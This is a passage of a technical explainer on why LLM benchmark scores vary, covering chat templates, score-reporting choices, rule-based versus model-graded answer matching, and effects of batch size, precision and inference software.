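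| Protocol | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 14.6 |
| Chat template, 15 tokens | 9.1 | 67.5 |
| Chat template, 100 tokens | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Chat template, 100 tokens, simpler instruction | 81.3 | 87.0 |

Llama 2 was 46 points ahead of Llama 3 without the template and 58 points behind with it. Neither gap reflects how well the models read. Without the template, nearly three quarters of Llama 3's outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", as if the prompt were a form. With it, Llama 2 started with phrases like "Here is the answer for doc", which used up the 15-token output limit before it reached the answer. When both models had the template, a higher output limit, and an instruction without the five-token limit or "NO-RES", Llama 3 was 5.7 points ahead.

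*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount, so it omits the template. It builds on an earlier study whose code used the template for three Qwen models but not for Llama 3.2 3B, so a comparison between those families would have mixed two protocols.

#### Examples as turns or as one block

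An evaluator who uses the template also has to decide where to put the worked examples. Su and colleagues put them all in one user message, so only the separator marked where each example ended. The harness tasks based on Meta's data put the examples in separate turns, so the template's markers separate them and the prompt becomes a conversation in which every earlier reply is, for example, a single letter. This difference could explain some of the gap between Su's MMLU scores and Meta's, but Su and colleagues didn't compare the two layouts.

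Splitting a prompt into separate turns can also expose the answers to the model. In an earlier project that Xu and Chen audited, the software had sent the reference answer to each test question as if it were a previous reply from the model. Repeating the experiment on new questions didn't reveal the fault, because the software sent those answers too.

#### System prompts and reasoning modes

A system prompt is text that comes before the conversation, usually general instructions. It can't always be the same for every model, because some templates have no place for one. Gemma 2's doesn't, so Su and colleagues had to leave it out when they tested naming the separator. An evaluator could move the text into the user message, but the models would then receive it in different ways.

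Some models, including SmolLM3, have a reasoning mode that an evaluator can switch on or off. On BoolQ, Xu and Chen got 84.1 percent from SmolLM3 with reasoning off and 76.7 percent with it on and a limit of 512 tokens. Almost all of the gap came from questions where the model hadn't produced a readable answer within the limit. On questions it answered in both modes, reasoning made little difference. MMLU-Pro questions take longer to reason through. With reasoning on, the limit cut off about 90 percent of the outputs and the model scored 9.8 percent, compared with 35.3 percent with reasoning off.

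These figures reflect the 512-token limit more than the effect of reasoning. On CREAK, a set of claims to judge true or false, reasoning with a 2,048-token limit did better than any searched condition without reasoning. A short instruction that Xu and Chen wrote by hand also did better than those conditions.

### Which score to report

Evaluators disagree about what to publish when the score depends on the template. Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same benchmark with four reasonable templates. The scores are invented and given as percentages.

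| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Mean | Best | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 84 | 62 | 69 | 74 | 84 | 62–84 |
| B | 78 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 77–79 |

An evaluator who used only template 1 would report that A is 3 points better, while one who used only template 3 would report that B is 15 points better. B's mean score is 4 points higher, but A's best score is 5 points higher. The ranges show that A's score depends heavily on the template and B's hardly at all, but they don't show which model is better.

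**One fixed template** takes the least compute and is the easiest to repeat, and most benchmarks and leaderboards use one. It can be good enough for a rough comparison. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran 15 models with three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 3.4 points across the prompts, while the best and worst models were 24.2 points apart. The top and bottom groups stayed the same, but models in the middle changed places, and one moved seven positions.

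The chosen template may favour one model. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the models had the same best template for only about 30 percent of datasets, so even a carefully chosen template would be unfair to some of them.

**The mean over many templates** reduces the influence of any one template. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who are presenting a new model, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. It requires running the evaluation once per template. The mean also depends on which templates are included, and a developer who would never use template 3 has little reason to mark A down for it.

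**The best score per model** suits someone who is building one application and can choose the prompt. That person should pick A and use template 2. But a model may rarely reach its best score. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B ranked first with a best score of 74 percent, although their mean scores were 17 and 15 percent.

Chance inflates the best score when many prompts are tried, just as it inflates the higher of the two scores under OLMES, so the winning prompt should be tested again on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget was small. It suggests ranking prompts by the lower end of their confidence interval, which favours prompts that are reliably good.

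Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a compromise that multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the mean. For the two models above, this gives

$$A:\ 0.84\times(1-0.10)=0.756\qquad\qquad B:\ 0.79\times(1-0.01)\approx 0.782$$

so B is ahead. They intend it for products such as chatbots, which need good results from many different prompts.

Sclar and colleagues favour reporting **the full range** of scores, since it shows how far the score depends on layout. To keep the cost down, their software tests formats on small batches of questions and spends most of its budget on the formats that look best or worst. Covering 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. However, the range can only widen as evaluators try more templates, and a single odd template can set one end of it. In Su's results, Gemma 2 9B's range on CommonsenseQA is 16.4 points, but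 only 2.4 without the question mark.

#### Templates and the margin of error

Ordinary confidence intervals leave out this source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the prompt. If an evaluator draws k templates at random and runs them all on the same n questions, the standard error of the mean score is roughly

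$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across templates and p is the accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, σ was 6.0 points in Su's study, while the usual error from the 14,042 questions is only 0.4. With one separator drawn at random, the standard error is therefore 6.0 points, and with twelve it is 1.8. Real evaluators don't choose at random, and most would pick a line break long before a question mark, so the uncertainty in practice is probably smaller.

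#### Is the scoring to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to templates comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models with 12 templates each and compared the usual scoring rules with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which assessed whether each written answer meant the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's scores ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge, so their ranking became nearly stable.

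This weakens the case for running many templates, at least if evaluators can use a judge. Su and colleagues used likelihood scoring for their open-weight models, so their spreads might also have been smaller with a judge. But on the multiple-choice sets, Hua and colleagues replaced the scoring rule with a judge and, at the same time, had the models write answers instead of comparing their probabilities. The gain in stability also varied. On GPQA, the science benchmark, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only to 0.50.

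Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the results were more mixed than the averages. The choice of template affected whether the model answered correctly on 7 of the 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, 17 from NarrativeQA (which asks about books and film scripts), and 24 from GPQA.

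## Extracting and matching free-text answers from 36 models

Hua and colleagues found that scores varied less across templates with a model-based judge than with the usual scoring rules. Faults in such rules made the DROP scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard unreliable. Even rules that work as designed mark some correct answers wrong, and they do so much more often for some models than for others.

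*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 36 open-weight instruct models from 11 families, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 15 benchmarks: six multiple-choice, five maths and four reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA, DROP and CoQA).

### One set of outputs, marked twice

The prompts contained no worked examples. For reading comprehension, the model received the passage, the question and an instruction to end with "Final answer: X", where X is the exact span of the passage that answers the question. It could reason before answering, within a limit of 2,048 tokens for the whole output.

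The rule-based marking then used a regular expression to extract the text after "Final answer:" in each output. For multiple-choice questions, that text had to match the right letter exactly. For maths, a program called Math-Verify compared it with the reference expression. For reading comprehension, ROUGE-L scored it based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the reference answer. The study's default cut-off for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so an answer presumably needed a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

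To find out which answers were correct, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark the same outputs. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the full output. Eleven people marked a sample of 3,212 outputs and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5 percent of them. Agreement on the four reading benchmarks was between 96.7 and 97.1 percent.

A third of the 80 disagreements involved answers that a marker could reasonably judge either way. People had misread 19 percent of the disagreements and Nemotron 17 percent. An error rate of 2.5 percent is small compared with the 20- or 30-point differences discussed below. But the agreement figures are broken down only by benchmark, so they don't show whether Nemotron marked some model families more leniently.

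### Parse failures and matching failures

In a parse failure, the rules find no answer. For the CoQA question "What is the ISA?", the reference answer is "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama 3 1B gave the full name and explained it in a sentence, but left out "Final answer:", so it got no credit.

In a matching failure, the rules extract the correct answer but mark it wrong. For example, Falcon 3 7B ended its response to a maths problem with "Final answer:" and the correct number, 45, inside formatting commands that draw a box around it. The rules compared this with the plain "45" and found no match.

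The table shows the points lost to each kind of failure, averaged over the four reading benchmarks. The loss is the score under Nemotron's marks minus the score under the rules.

| Model | Lost in parsing | Lost in matching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 18.1 | 5.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 3B | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.1 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 |
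| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

Parse failures mostly affect small models. Llama 3 1B left out the closing line in 53 percent of its DROP outputs, which lowered its score by 20.4 points. The drop was smaller than 53 points because more than half of those answers were wrong anyway. Llama 3 70B left the line out in at most 0.3 percent of its outputs on any reading benchmark.

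Gemma 3 27B almost never left out "Final answer:", yet it lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to long answers after that phrase. Small models lose less in matching partly because they answer fewer questions correctly to begin with.

These losses are net figures, so they could hide wrong answers that the rules marked as correct. The study also reports how often the rules and Nemotron disagreed, which makes it possible to separate the two. On DROP, they disagreed on 32.6 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers, and its score fell by 31.1 points. If u is the percentage of answers that only Nemotron accepted and v the percentage that only the rules accepted, then

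$$u+v=32.6,\qquad u-v=31.1,\qquad\text{so}\quad u\approx 31.9,\quad v\approx 0.8$$

The rules were therefore almost never too generous to this model. The same calculation for Phi-4 14B on SQuAD 2.0 gives 46.3 and 0.8.

### A correct sentence that scores 0.33

Suppose a question asks which team won a football game, and the reference is "Denver Broncos". The model ends with "Final answer: The team that won the game was the Denver Broncos". The answer has ten words, the reference has two, and the longest shared sequence, L, is also two words long. ROUGE-L is then

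$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{|a|+|r|}=\frac{2\times 2}{10+2}\approx 0.33$$

where |a| and |r| are the lengths of the answer and the reference. With a threshold of 0.5, the rules mark the answer wrong.

An answer that contains the whole reference passes only if it is at most three times as long:

$$\frac{2|r|}{|a|+|r|}\ge 0.5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |a|\le 3|r|$$

A one-word reference therefore allows two extra words, and a five-word reference allows ten. Most references in these benchmarks are short, so even a brief sentence is often too long.

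### How the ranking changes

On SQuAD 2.0, the losses ranged from about 10 to more than 45 points, which changed the order of the models.

| Model | Outputs without a readable answer (%) | Points lost | Change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 45.5 | Down 18 |
| LFM-2 2.6B | 3.2 | 33.5 | Down 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 29.4 | Down 1 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.1 | 19.2 | Up 10 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.2 | 18.0 | Up 14 |
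| LFM-2 1.2B | 0.2 | 13.2 | Up 13 |

Phi-4 14B falls 18 places among the 36 models, from the top half of the ranking to the bottom half. Falcon 3 7B gains 27.5 points relative to Phi-4 14B from the change of scoring method alone. Both models wrote the closing line nearly every time, so the difference came from what they wrote after it.

The SQuAD 2.0 prompt may also have lowered scores, because it requires an exact span and offers no way to abstain. If the test included the unanswerable questions, a model that correctly identified one had no set wording for its output, which would rarely match a reference. The models best at identifying these questions would then lose the most, which could account for part of Phi-4 14B's loss.

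Multiple-choice scores also changed, although the rules only had to extract a letter. Llama 3 8B lost 38.1 points on ARC-Challenge, nearly all of them at the matching step. The regular expression takes everything after "Final answer:", so an answer such as "B) wet palms" would not exactly match "B".

### Answering without reasoning

Evaluators could try to prevent long outputs by telling the model to write only the closing line. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared this strict instruction with the original one and with no format instruction. The scores below are percentages, averaged over all the models. A judge model had to mark the answers, because the rules can't extract answers without a set format.

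| Benchmark | Closing line only | Reasoning, then closing line | No set format |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 48.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| CoQA | 71.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 |

The strict instruction lowered the DROP score by 11.8 points. Many DROP questions require counting or subtraction, and the model had no room to write out the steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score fell by 30.5 points. A strict format makes answers easier to extract, but more of them are wrong.

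Scores on the reading benchmarks were highest when the prompt set no answer format, 4.3 to 11.4 points above scores with the original instruction. Part of the reason may be that the original instruction tells the model to copy its answer from the passage, where CoQA's "yes" and "no" answers and DROP's calculated ones often don't appear. A model that follows the instruction then has to copy some other phrase. Another possible reason is that the grader is more lenient with a long answer that mentions the reference answer somewhere.

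### Whether exact match and F1 would do better

Few published reading comprehension scores use ROUGE-L with a threshold, so the size of these losses may differ under exact match and token F1. Exact match is stricter. It gives the Broncos sentence 0 and would do the same for "the Denver Broncos team", which passes the ROUGE-L threshold.

Token F1 is harder to compare with the ROUGE-L threshold because it can give an answer either more or less credit. Normalisation removes three articles from the Broncos sentence, leaving seven words, so the answer gets an F1 of 4/9, or 0.44, but no credit under the threshold. A correct answer that just passes the threshold gets full credit, but only about half under F1. ROUGE-L is also looser than DROP's own F1 in that it can pass an answer with the wrong number.

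*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual metrics, exact match and F1, with the marks given by three model graders. It tested eight open-weight models on DROP, HotpotQA and two similar datasets, Quoref and 2WikiMultiHopQA. These are some of the results for DROP, from about 1,000 questions.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Mistral 7B as grader | Llama 3.3 70B as grader | Qwen2.5 72B as grader |
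|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 83.3 |

The losses are at least as large as those with ROUGE-L. Llama 3.1 70B scores 49.1 points lower under exact match than with Qwen2.5 as the grader, and 32.5 points lower under F1. The order of models also changes. Gemma 2 9B leads Qwen2 72B by 26.5 points under exact match and 23.6 under F1, but trails it by 4.5 to 9.8 points with all three graders.

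Ho and colleagues also had people mark 1,288 answers. The correlation with human marks was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best grader, Qwen2.5 72B. The exact match figure is probably too low, because a typical sample would have included many exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the human-marked sample matched exactly, yet the model scored 34.2 percent on exact match on DROP and 61.0 percent on Quoref.

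Word overlap does better in *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge. In comparisons of whole systems on the text questions, ROUGE-L and similar metrics had correlations above 0.85 with human judgments. *CUS-QA* suggests this is because many of the answers are names. A name has few alternative wordings, but a model can still put it in a long sentence, as in the Broncos example. Overlap metrics are therefore safer for comparing models that write answers of similar length, which the 36 models evidently didn't do.

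### Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on MMLU

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) ran a smaller comparison to decide how to score its own model, part of the EuroLLM family of open models for European languages. It tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked for answers in the form "the answer is X". One person marked all 1,200 answers. The table gives the percentage correct according to the rules, then the person.

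| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80, 80 | 79, 85 | 84, 89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59, 59 | 59, 73 | 56, 66 |
| GPQA | 46, 46 | 54, 62 | 42, 50 |
| GSM8K | 82, 93 | 59, 90 | 57, 92 |

On MMLU, Gemma is one point ahead of Qwen when rules score the answers and five points behind when a person does. The average of three model graders also puts Qwen ahead, 84 to 80. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the reversal to Gemma following the requested format more closely. The other models often put the answer in bold, italics or a box, and the rules didn't cover every variation.

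Gemma's one-point lead is a single question out of 100, so this reversal is weak evidence by itself. MMLU-Pro is more convincing, because the two models tie under the rules but are 14 questions apart according to the person. The 36-model study found a similar pattern on MMLU. The rules lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 27.9 points, dropping it 19 places, and raised Gemma 3 27B's by 0.3 points, moving it up four.

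The two studies aren't fully independent, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and Boizard worked on both. The EuroLLM team also had a stake in the choice of method, since under the rules its 22B model lost 12.7 points on MMLU and fell eight places. But the human marks support the team's decision to use graders.

### Looser rules

The easiest remedy is to relax the rules, for example by lowering the matching threshold. When Ho and colleagues lowered their F1 threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the correlation with human marks rose only from 0.40 to 0.45, still well below the 0.65 of their weakest grader. An evaluator could also accept any answer that contains the reference, but then "not the Denver Broncos" would be marked correct.

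An evaluator can write more patterns to parse the answers. The EuroLLM team considered designing the best rule for each model but decided that it would take too much tedious work. The work would also have to be repeated for each new model.

Another option is to use a model only when the rules find no answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice and numerical questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the backup. GPT-4o mini graded free-form answers directly. Across all of these question types, the software got a usable result from 99.9 percent of outputs. People checked 1,280 of the results and agreed with 98.7 percent of them. Most of the checks covered answers that the software had marked wrong or couldn't read, so they would have missed many wrong answers marked as correct.

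This combination does little for reading comprehension, where most of the losses come after parsing. In the 36-model study, the rules agreed with Nemotron on 73.0 percent of reading answers. Agreement rose to 75.2 percent when a trained grader handled only the parse failures, and to 89.2 percent when it marked every answer. It would be better to accept exact matches automatically and send all other answers to the grader, which would catch failures both during and after parsing. Ho and colleagues describe this as the ideal use of a grader.

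### Small and large graders

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built their grader from EuroBERT, a model with 210 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. The grader takes the question, the answer and the reference, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on about a million answers that Nemotron had marked. The table shows the percentage of the time that different methods agreed with Nemotron.

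| Method | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 75.6 | 72.3 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Trained EuroBERT | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, as released | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained | 90.1 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, as released | 86.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, as released | 89.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 92.5 |

The comparison favours the trained graders because they learned from Nemotron's marks and are then tested against them. Their training also included questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0. On CoQA and DROP, which were not in the training data, Gemma 3 12B does better than EuroBERT. Qwen3 0.6B, a small model not trained for grading, is no use as a grader because it agrees with Nemotron less often than the rules do on three of the four benchmarks.

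Nemotron's own mistakes also affect these figures. A grader agrees with a person if it matches a correct mark from Nemotron or differs from an incorrect one. If ρ is the share of Nemotron's marks that agree with people's, and A is the grader's agreement with Nemotron, then its agreement with people is

$$A_{\text{human}}=\rho A+(1-\rho)(1-A)$$

On the reading benchmarks, ρ averages 0.968, which gives 86.7 percent for EuroBERT and 71.5 percent for the rules. The formula assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to Nemotron's. EuroBERT may have learned some of Nemotron's errors, in which case its figure could be as low as 86.0 percent.

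Training took about 20 GPU hours. Marking one answer takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor, so marking one model's answers to the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0 takes about 40 minutes.

A commercial grader costs more. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of marking 43,640 answers to text benchmarks at $39 with GPT-5.4 mini and $261 with GPT-5.5. At those rates, marking one model's SQuAD 2.0 answers would cost about $11 or $71.

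Lee and colleagues also trained a grader with 0.6 billion parameters that runs without a GPU. It was right on 85.0 percent of 1,566 human-checked cases, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, 90.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. They deliberately included many disputed cases, so all the graders would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Large open-weight graders can also come close to human grades. In *ListQA* (2026), where each answer is a list of facts, GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched human grades on 92.8 percent of 3,313 list items. It gave all three tested models slightly lower scores than people did.

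### Following a format as a skill

One objection to graders is that a model told to end with an exact span should do so. Software that reads the output may need the answer in a fixed form, in which case a correct sentence in the wrong form is a failure. The objection applies to matching failures too, because Gemma 3 27B wrote "Final answer:" as instructed but often followed it with more than a span.

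Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect a measure of reading comprehension. *EuroLLM-22B* takes the same view and measures formatting separately with IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow explicit instructions. Its results suggest that the rules don't measure this ability well. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B have similar IFEval scores (80.7, 81.9 and 82.8), but the rules lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 11 points, Qwen's by 31 and Llama's by 35.

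The ability to write a readable closing line also varies between tasks. Llama 3 70B wrote one for nearly every reading question in the 36-model study, but failed to do so for 92.1 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Llama 3 8B failed on only 18.5 percent. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at following instructions, so it may have used a maths answer format it learned in training.

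The ROUGE-L threshold is also a poor test of whether a model followed the instruction. A six-word answer passes if it contains a two-word reference and fails if it contains a one-word reference, although it breaks the instruction equally in both cases. An evaluator who cares about format can report the share of answers in the requested form alongside the share that are correct, so that readers can tell format errors from wrong answers.

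### What a graded score depends on

When a model grades the answers, the score depends on the choice of grader instead of on a pattern and a threshold. In Ho and colleagues' study, the same Mistral 7B v0.1 outputs scored 57.9 percent on Quoref with Qwen2.5 72B as the grader and 80.5 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.7 and 90.6 percent with the same two graders, so the choice of grader can change the gap between two models. Ho and colleagues found no sign that graders favour their own answers or those of models from the same family.

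The grader's prompt is also part of the protocol, though its wording had little effect in Ho and colleagues' tests, and graders often did best with no worked examples and no passage. A trained grader's accuracy also depends on the form of the answers it was trained on. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained EuroBERT on answers with the closing line and tested it on reading comprehension answers without one, it agreed with the reference marks 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.6 percent when it was trained on free-form answers.

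When a grader writes its verdict, the evaluator has to extract it from the output, which brings back the parsing problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examined seven graders that were supposed to give a score from 1 to 10. For each grader, more than half of the unreadable verdicts either expressed the score in words or reached the length limit before giving one.

Graders can also mark wrong answers as correct. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 53.4 percent when the harness ran its code and 83.6 percent when their grader only read it. Some of that gap may come from correct code that the harness failed to extract, but a grader can easily miss a bug in code it doesn't run.

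Lee and colleagues warn that scores from a commercial grader drift when the provider changes its version. An evaluator can keep using the same version of an open-weight grader and publish its name, settings and prompt with the scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released the outputs of all 36 models and the grades assigned using Nemotron, so anyone can run the same answers through a different grader and see which models' scores change.

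## Inference software, numerical precision and batch size

A model's score can change with the batch size, which is the number of prompts it processes together, even when the weights, prompt and scoring code stay the same. In 2023 a user trying to reproduce the Open LLM Leaderboard's DROP results reported, in *drop score unreproducable in local server*, that F1 was 0.206 at a batch size of 2 and 0.146 at a batch size of 8. Leaderboard staff replied that they always used a batch size of 1 and knew that batch size affected scores on generative tasks.

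This is one user's report, and DROP's scoring was faulty at the time. But the user also said the model wrote nothing on a question where the leaderboard's copy had an answer, which suggests a fault in how the software prepared the batch.

The most likely fault is in the padding. All prompts in a batch must be the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens and supplies a mask so that the model ignores them. A larger batch is more likely to contain a very long prompt, so the others usually need more padding. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) describes faulty masks as a common error and warns that padding after the prompt, instead of before it, can corrupt the output. In *Different model.generate() predictions between batched and unbatched/padded token inputs*, a user ran one prompt with and without padding. The model generated "open the microwave door" as the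 next step in one case and "put the food in the microwave" in the other.

Truncation is a less likely cause. DROP prompts are long, and truncating them could remove part of the passage, but the cut would normally depend on each prompt's length, not on the batch size.

### How rounding changes an answer

Batch size can also affect the output of software that has no faults, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a model answering the footbridge question has written "The". The next word could be "flood", with a score of 1.01, or "spring", whose score is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004. If the computer starts with 1.00, it rounds each new total back to 1.00, and the small terms disappear. If it adds the small terms first, they survive:

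$$
\begin{aligned}
(((1.00+0.004)+0.004)+0.004)+0.004&\;\to\;1.00\\
1.00+(0.004+0.004+0.004+0.004)=1.016&\;\to\;1.02
\end{aligned}
$$

With the first order, "flood" ranks highest and the model outputs "The flood of 1951", which gets an exact match score of 0. With the second order, "spring" ranks highest and the model outputs "The spring flood of 1951", which scores 1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the batch size. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one prompt alone. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial results. The same prompt therefore gets different rounding at different batch sizes.

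*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more common explanation, that the order of operations depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause, since repeating the same multiplication on the same GPU always gives the same result. On a shared server, though, the batch size changes with the number of other users, so the output looks random to each user. Evaluators who use their own machine and a fixed batch size can therefore usually get repeatable results.

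Rounding changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Once one token differs, all the text after it can differ too. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

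### Precision and long answers

The number format determines how much the computer rounds. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in each format on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a maths contest with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

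| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to diverge. The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three problems on a 30-problem test. On MATH500, the same model wrote different text for over 90 percent of problems in BF16, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, because most of the differences in wording didn't change whether the answer was right.

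These were maths and programming tests. Rounding should matter less in reading comprehension, where answers are often only a few words long, and less still when the harness just compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.

### Hidden settings in inference programs

Much larger differences come from settings the user may not know about. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, with five other programs for running models: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. They used FP16, a batch size of 1 and the same prompts, and always took the most probable token. The table gives the gap in points between each model's scores with its best and worst programs. SimpleQA Verified tests models closed-book on short factual questions.

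| Model | SimpleQA Verified | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 1.0 | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Ollama caused both of the large gaps on GSM8K. It added a start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one, and it applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Removing the extra marker raised Llama's score by 8.3 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 1.7. Together, these gains almost exactly match the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and Transformers. For the DeepSeek model, the same two changes added 7.4 and 11.7 points. LMDeploy also added a marker to the DeepSeek model's prompts, which lowered that model's score by 4.7 points.

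Apart from Ollama's results for these two models and LMDeploy's for the DeepSeek model, each model's GSM8K score varies by at most 0.4 points. A repetition penalty could be especially harmful in reading comprehension if the program also applies it to tokens that appear in the prompt, because the model often has to copy its answer from the passage.

The gaps on GPQA are harder to interpret because the test has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. In one case, the order of two models depended on the program: Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by five questions in Transformers but trailed it by one in LMDeploy. LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens arbitrarily. When Pape and colleagues made it follow Transformers' tie-breaking rule, the DeepSeek model answered seven fewer questions correctly.

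### Factual questions in five frameworks

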